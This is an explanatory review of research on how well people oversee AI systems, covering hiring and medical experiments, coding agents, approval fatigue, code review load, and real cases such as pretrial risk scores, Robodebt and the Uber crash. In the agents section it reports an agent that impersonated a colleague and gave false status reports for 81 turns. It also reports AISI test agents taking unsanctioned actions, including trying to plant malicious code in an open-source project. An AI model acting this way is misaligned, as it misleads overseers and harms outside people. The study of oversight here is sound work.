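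This experiment is limited evidence of how doctors behave in practice, because the disease was invented and participants couldn't draw on their medical knowledge. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label may have been reasonable when participants knew so little else. That would justify the treatment decisions better than the ratings, which participants gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The effect may also have little to do with AI. The experiment had no comparison group whose labels came from a person, and the same researchers had previously found the same pattern among members of the public without describing the labels as AI-based.

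### Biased advice in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. The researchers, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

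The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants did timed addition, which represented job performance, and decided how much of a sum of money to pay back, which represented repaying a loan. The researchers then trained AI models on the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.

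Each professional then chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, advice from a generic model or no AI. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They were still as likely to follow their model's advice as those with the fair model were.

The AI's advice affected whom the professionals chose. Without it, they favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men instead. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not remove nationality bias.

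The professionals didn't follow either model closely, so this was not a simple case of automation bias. Even when one applicant's overall grade was well above the other's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret the behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine. The professionals rejected a lot of advice, but no more of it when it came from the discriminatory model. In signal detection terms, they had a low threshold for overriding the AI but little sensitivity to whether it was fair.

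The finding that professionals put company interests above fairness comes from follow-up interviews and workshops, for which 13 of them volunteered. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen people are too few to show how common this attitude was among the 1,411, but the interviews suggest that some overseers would let a discriminatory recommendation stand even if they recognised it. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the research, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

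In an American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people recruited online to choose three of five applicants to interview. Four applicants had similar qualifications, and of these two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers exclude responses from people who weren't paying attention. Participants had four minutes to read all five résumés.

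Participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates when they had no AI advice or advice that favoured neither group. When a simulated AI recommended only the white applicants for high-status jobs, participants chose more white than non-white applicants about 90% of the time. When it recommended only the non-white applicants, participants favoured non-white applicants about as often. They also followed milder biases closely. In one condition, about 74% of the AI's recommendations for high-status jobs favoured white applicants, and participants favoured white applicants 75% of the time.

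Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were still partly swayed by them, shifting their choices by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white applicants for high-status jobs. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing seemed to make people about 13% more likely to select applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

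The 90% figure probably overstates how readily a recruiter would follow an AI against the evidence. The four main applicants were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI's advice to break a tie. Participants were not selected as hiring professionals, and each saw only one set of applicants with the most extreme bias, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. But real recruiters also choose between similar applicants under time pressure, and small preferences can add up across thousands of decisions.

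### Are people and AI better together than apart?

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

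The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, combining the two tended to beat either one (g = 0.46). Adding people to an AI that was already better than them made performance worse than using the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from another team's research, in both of which the AI was 73% accurate. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its answers. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That adds to the case for choosing overseers who could do the job unaided, but it also means overseeing single outputs may become less useful as AI systems become better at the task than their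 overseers.

More recent experiments show the same overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team used an automated system to update the analysis and found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by an average of g = 0.53 across 1,955 results. Only 171 of these results included a score for the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Results varied greatly between experiments, so a particular combination could do much better or worse than these averages.

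A fairer test of an overseer is whether they improve on the AI's own results, particularly when the AI is wrong. Doing better than people working alone is not evidence of good oversight, because someone can do that without catching a single error, by accepting every output from an AI that is better at the task than they are.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) comes closer to such a test. On average, people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, and they improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone. But in a second set of data, where people received the AI's advice and could not interact with it, they gained nothing when the AI was wrong. Many high-risk systems work this way. The hiring software, for example, gives the manager a score but no way to ask follow-up questions. How well people worked with AI was also only moderately related to how well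 they solved problems alone, so the person who performs best alone will not always be the best one to pair with an AI.

The pessimistic averages may partly reflect how researchers design their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, participants did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice, and were never told whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback. In those, combinations of people and AI tended to slightly outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in the rest they tended to do slightly worse (g = −0.17).

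Neither average was clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative. None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so something else about those ten papers could explain their better results. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments got immediate feedback on all 60 patients and still misjudged the drug. Feedback may help most when it clearly shows whether the AI was right, and a single patient's recovery does not show that.

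### What laboratory tasks leave out

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer to every case, which a hospital or employer often doesn't. They can also show that wrong advice causes worse decisions by assigning people at random. But it is hard to estimate from experiments how many errors a trained professional would catch at work.

AI errors are much more common in most experiments than in practice. Half of the heart-sound recommendations were wrong, whereas a radiologist using good software might see one wrong output in a hundred. She would have to stay alert through long periods in which checking seemed pointless, which is a reason to expect lower catch rates in practice. A 40-case experiment can't show whether she would stay alert.

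Other differences could make professionals do better than participants. A cardiologist normally knows the patient's symptoms and history and can order another test or ask a colleague, but the heart-sound experiment allowed none of this. Someone who uses the same system for a year may learn where it goes wrong, but may also come to trust it too much or lose practice at working without it.

Real stakes are also hard to reproduce in an experiment. The Joint Research Centre's professionals earned about €4 to €6 on average, and no real applicant lost a job or a loan because of their choices. A doctor who might harm a patient has a much stronger reason to check carefully, but may also be tired, short of time and worried about having to defend an override in court. The junior clinicians who missed most of GPT-4o's errors did no better when the stakes were higher, but those stakes were simulated.

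## Can people oversee AI agents that act on their own?

In most of the experiments described so far, an AI system gave one answer and a person accepted or rejected it. An AI agent uses tools to plan and carry out a series of actions, such as searching websites, editing files or sending messages, and it may work for a long time before anyone looks at the result. Most of the evidence on overseeing agents comes from software development, where people use them heavily and tests can often show whether the work is right.

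### What changes when a system acts in many steps

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An overseer who checked near the end would have seen only a plausible status report, and would have had to read back to the renaming to find out what had gone wrong.

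That kind of reading is slow, because a record of an agent's work can include its plan, its written reasoning, every tool it used and everything the tools returned. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first error typically came 18% of the way through a run, and its visible effect came much later. In 72% of the runs, the record already contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents mostly ignored it. An overseer could have used that evidence, if they had known which of many lines to look at. (An AI model did the reading and labelling for this study. It also covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs contain similar warning signs.)

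An agent's actions can also be hard to undo. A radiologist can correct a report before anyone treats the patient, but an agent may already have sent the email or made the payment by the time someone reviews its work. Restarting the agent from an earlier point doesn't reverse those effects, and it may not fix the agent. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 of them, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated.

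Finally, an agent's errors can look like finished work. A program with a silent defect may pass every test its developer runs.

### What developers do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. The developers described four kinds of oversight, two of which happen before the agent starts the task.

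| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must not delete | Agents didn't always follow the instructions |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces | Developers couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Live monitoring | Glanced at the agent's actions and reasoning, and stopped it if necessary | Correcting an agent in the middle of a task was unreliable |
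| Later review | Read the code, ran tests and asked for corrections | Code they hadn't written took longer to understand, and every correction meant another review |

Developers talked most about reviewing agents' work afterwards and rarely monitored the agents live. The researchers think this is because developers gave the agents small tasks that the agents finished quickly. How carefully people reviewed the results depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

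Reviewers also took shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although several pointed out that this works only if the tests are good. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When the subject was new to them, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

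Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably the riskiest of these habits, since knowledge of the subject is the best-supported predictor of catching errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone could review. That seems fair, but interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the developers also worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now take on much longer tasks, for which a quick glance during the work is less likely to be enough.

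### How people miss a silent defect

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* measured how many errors got through. Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, used a coding agent to write six short functions in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, visibly broken for another and had a hidden defect in the third. Automatic checks flagged and explained the visible fault but passed the code with the hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing in each function, participants could read the code, try it on their own examples, question the agent and make changes.

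Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so an employer would learn little by asking reviewers how sure they were.

In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges and subtracted refunds, but its code ignored refunds. A participant could rerun the supplied example, or run a sensible test with a cancelled charge, and still miss the defect. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. The participant then had to notice that the balance was wrong, find the cause and correct it.

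The researchers traced how far participants got in each case:

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Participant tested a plausible risk, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
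| Participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required checks, but in 29 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they never tested anything specific to the task. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The main difficulty was therefore deciding what to test. Asking the agent to "check the code" didn't solve this problem, because participants still had to know what the agent had and hadn't tested.

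Programming skill helped people fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that employers shouldn't treat frequent use of agents as a qualification for overseeing them.

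Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. But they also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A deployer that judged reviewers by their number of clicks or messages could therefore reward those who miss defects.

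Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. They recognised more of the defects in the second round, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant said the first results had made them think there might be a trap.

After a visible failure, people's suspicion may fade as soon as they see one correct task. When a silent defect came straight after a visibly broken task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. But the second figure comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the task, but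 they call it suggestive, and a larger experiment could easily find a smaller effect.

### Can a better display help?

If people don't know what to check, the agent's interface could show them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser to carry out tasks such as shopping or finding information.

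In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year would save with annual passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

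The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. A flowchart showed its main actions in order, a short text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so this is weak evidence for the ranking. Participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still include a misread price, and a flowchart leaves out that kind of detail.

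For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full display, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and two answers in each set were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
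| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The four-point gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that both came from accepting correct answers, since participants rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. That is a real benefit, but participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24.

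The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it was largest when people were wrong. The design may have contributed by putting a green tick beside any requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was false. The estimates of time and confidence are imprecise because there were so few participants. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between displays.

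### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask the user for permission before they act, but a long task can produce dozens or hundreds of requests, and users may stop reading them. This is known as approval fatigue.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies design and deploy agents makes them hard to oversee, a problem they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must pursue their own goal while judging the safety of each step, and agents produce material faster than anyone can read it. Users who delegate heavily also lose their skills.

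The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a provider trains its agent on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent would learn to write summaries that way, making careless approval even more likely. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper includes no measurements of it in agents. Much of the paper's evidence on declining skills comes from older forms of automation and from chatbots.

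Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful reader would approve them too, so this figure doesn't show how many users approve without reading. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may pay more attention to plans, or find more in them to disagree with.

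An experiment in the same article gives a better idea of how carefully people read. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is what one would expect from fatigue. (Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been faster clickers from the start.)

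Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. People rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total to just 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were also working in a test environment and had no projects of their own to protect. Even so, people caught only 13.6% of commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, which strongly suggests that frequent approval requests don't make an agent safe. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

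Fewer approvals don't always mean less oversight. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of how people use the agent. Experienced users were less likely to approve each step, but they interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. They seem to have moved from in the loop to on the loop. The number of interruptions doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

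Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that fit this evidence fairly well. Developers could set firm limits on what an agent may do without approval, and group related actions so that a person can review them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate overseers and avoid appointing people who benefit from approving the work. Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. None of the studies described here tested the full set of remedies with agents.

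### When agents produce more than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no sign, in the measures it had, that working with agents weakens oversight enough to let more faulty work through. The study followed 802 developers for 28 months at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise.

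Over the same period, however, the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled, because total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These results support part of Mitchell and colleagues' position. People did less of the reviewing, and a larger share of their reviews were approvals without comment. But they may simply have been short of time. The study didn't test whether reviewers became less able to spot a defect, so it can't confirm that overseeing agents makes people worse at it.

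The steady rate of reverts could mean that automated review made up for the missing human review, that the missing reviews had rarely caught anything serious, or that reverts are a poor measure of quality. The researchers warn that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Code that ignores refunds might go unnoticed for months, and a developer who found it would probably correct it with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers estimate that, by April 2026, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They couldn't tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. Overall, the study provides good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but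 only weak evidence about slower damage.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people had written with AI closed without an explicit review.

The amount of review seems to depend on how heavily someone relies on agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For people who ran fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. The same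 kind of contributor had a rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't account for the whole difference.

If a developer's agents write three times as much code, the company needs about three times as much reviewing time, or some of the code will get less attention. Telling reviewers to be more careful won't solve this problem on its own. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer. For example, a company could let agents correct spelling in its documentation without review and keep its reviewers for code that handles payments.

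### A reviewer who stopped an agent

Human review can still prevent harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity evaluation when some of the agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. One of the people who maintain the project caught the code and refused to approve it.

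AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, so we can't infer much from the incident about how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. Nor can we estimate from one success how often human overseers would catch such behavior. But the maintainer had much of what an effective overseer needs: the ability to read the code, the authority to refuse it and a good reason to protect the project.

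However, the maintainer was not overseeing AISI's test, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and staff then contained the incident within about an hour. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It is now tightening controls on internet access and introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test.

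## Has oversight worked in systems already in use?

Overseers have corrected faulty systems in real use, mostly when they had their own information about a case and the power to act on it. Several of the systems described here are simple scoring rules or older software, not what most people now mean by AI. They are useful evidence because they also depended on a person to notice their errors.

### Call screeners who doubted a wrong score

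At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the agency should investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given them risk scores from 1 to 20 based on public records. If the program predicts a high enough risk that the child will later be removed from home, it labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". The worker then needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

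For a time, a technical fault gave the program wrong data, often by recording zeros where a family had a history with public services. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. The fault gave the researchers a rare chance to study real decisions based on wrong scores, because planting such errors would have been unethical.

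Workers sent 66% of all calls with the mandatory label for investigation, but only 57% of the calls that had the label by mistake. So they were modestly able to tell wrong labels from right ones, and they acted on that judgment even though rejecting a label required a supervisor's approval.

Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the recalculated score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigations suggest they chose well. More than half of the underestimated calls they sent on led the agency to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the others. However, the recalculated score is only a prediction, and the fault usually changed the displayed score only slightly.

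De-Arteaga and colleagues give some likely reasons for this success. Workers had heard the call, could look up the family's correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Staff who have always worked with a score might do worse. The workers' corrections didn't repair the program. They saw only the final score, and might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the data used to calculate it.

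A later study of four years of decisions at the same hotline (Cheng et al., 2022) found that the program alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were sent for investigation. Workers reduced the gap to 9%, but their effect on accuracy was less clear.

### Sharing mammograms between radiologists and software

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. Each may read hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could take over part of this work. It randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms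 that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the software's findings.

Sánchez reports that, in an early analysis of 80,033 women, mammogram screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The later results in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* are stronger. Detection was 29% higher with AI (6.4 per 1,000, compared with 5.0), without a significant rise in false alarms. Radiologists also did 44% less reading, or about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two.

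Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all cancers, by 6.7 percentage points, and correctly cleared the same share of women without cancer (98.5%).

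These results are good evidence for the whole arrangement, but they don't show how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. A Norwegian study of past mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, indicates how much depends on the radiologists. The software version used in MASAI gave a score below 10 to about 13% of the cancers that screening had found and 55% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read those mammograms, and that radiologist would have seen a reassuring score from the software.

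In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even when both readers had passed it. This worked better than conventional reading. This design avoids automation bias in the first two readings, but doesn't reduce the work of doing them.

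### When judges depart from a risk score

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release someone before trial. The score typically predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted similar scores for sentencing on the condition that judges remain free to disagree with them, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

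Judges do use that discretion. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports on 251,917 New York City cases from 2021 to 2023. When the city's assessment recommended release without bail, judges agreed in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. But we can't tell from these figures whether the judges were right to disagree.

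*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this with 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw a report with two risk scores, a recommendation and details that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness or a pretrial officer's concerns. They usually decided from this report, before a hearing of less than five minutes. They could override the recommendation, and did so in about 12% of cases where it favoured release and more than half of those where it favoured detention.

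A lenient judge will see more released defendants get into trouble because she releases more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 80 whom the algorithm rated safest. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved after release, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

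On average, defendants the judges released missed court or were arrested again 2.4 percentage points more often than those the algorithm would have released, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. Angelova and colleagues reported the same main findings in the 2025 journal version.

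The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and in similar-looking cases, so a court could not identify the better ones by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address and too little to serious warning signs. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

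In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges seem to have made better decisions than an algorithm would have made alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases, some with and some without the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and criminal history. Judges' decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations in 30% of cases when judges hadn't seen them and about 25% when they had. Seeing the PSA did not make judges' decisions more accurate, but following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

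The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. In Dane County, the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions, and the researchers counted this harshness as a fault in the recommendations. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether judges released the right people. A score can rank defendants well and still lead to bad recommendations if the cut-off for release is too strict.

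Each jurisdiction decides how to turn PSA scores into recommendations, and in Utah the recommendations were more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial there in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. The published figures imply that, when the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges required bail about 80% of the time if they hadn't seen the recommendation and 72% of the time if they had. In the cases where judges saw that recommendation, 14.8% of the people given cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 11.8% of those released without it. The judges may have noticed a real difference in risk, but Imai and colleagues warn that we can't tell from such raw figures whether bail was the right decision.

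Judges' incentives also affect when they follow advice. Kentucky judges already had risk predictions when the state added recommendations in 2011. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that recommendations against cash bail increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, while defendants' misconduct changed little.

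Discretion can also widen racial gaps. New York's assessment recommended release at similar rates for Black and white defendants, but in violent felony cases judges released 26% of Black defendants and 43% of white defendants without bail. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky's judges had earlier ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Virginia's judges, however, protected some young people from longer sentences by departing from a score that counted youth against them.

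Overall, these judges show little sign of automation bias. The research review *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and finds no evidence of over-reliance. In Virginia, the scores' influence declined over time, and in one large Texas county their effects on bail and detention lasted no more than two months. Most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode the algorithm poorly, so a warning against trusting it too much would not have helped them.

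### A benefits scheme that removed the human check

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, automated the search for welfare overpayments. It used simple data-matching, not AI. The program took a person's annual income from tax records and, if it had no better information, spread the total evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The calculation would show A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and could create a debt she didn't owe.

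Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, the government largely removed this step and expected recipients to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In effect, recipients became the overseers. They knew their own work history but often didn't understand the calculation, and each could dispute only their own debt.

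Other people recognised the problem. The royal commission that investigated the scheme found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging was not consistent with the law. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. But each decision settled only one person's case, and the department neither appealed nor stopped using the method. The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019. By then, according to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

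Several people spotted Robodebt's errors, but people with the authority to stop the scheme had warnings and did not act on them. The failure was in escalation, so the case is weak evidence about whether people can spot a system's errors.

### The driver of a self-driving test car

The safety driver in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, could see the road ahead and could have braked at any moment. But the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, as The Parliament Magazine notes, and it alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the collision. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels less than four metres in that time.

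The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated the crash, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The driver had been looking at her phone, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

They also found that Uber had made the driver's job harder and removed other safeguards. It had cut the crew from two people to one and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage. A second crew member, or a manager who watched the videos, might have noticed the phone use before anyone died.

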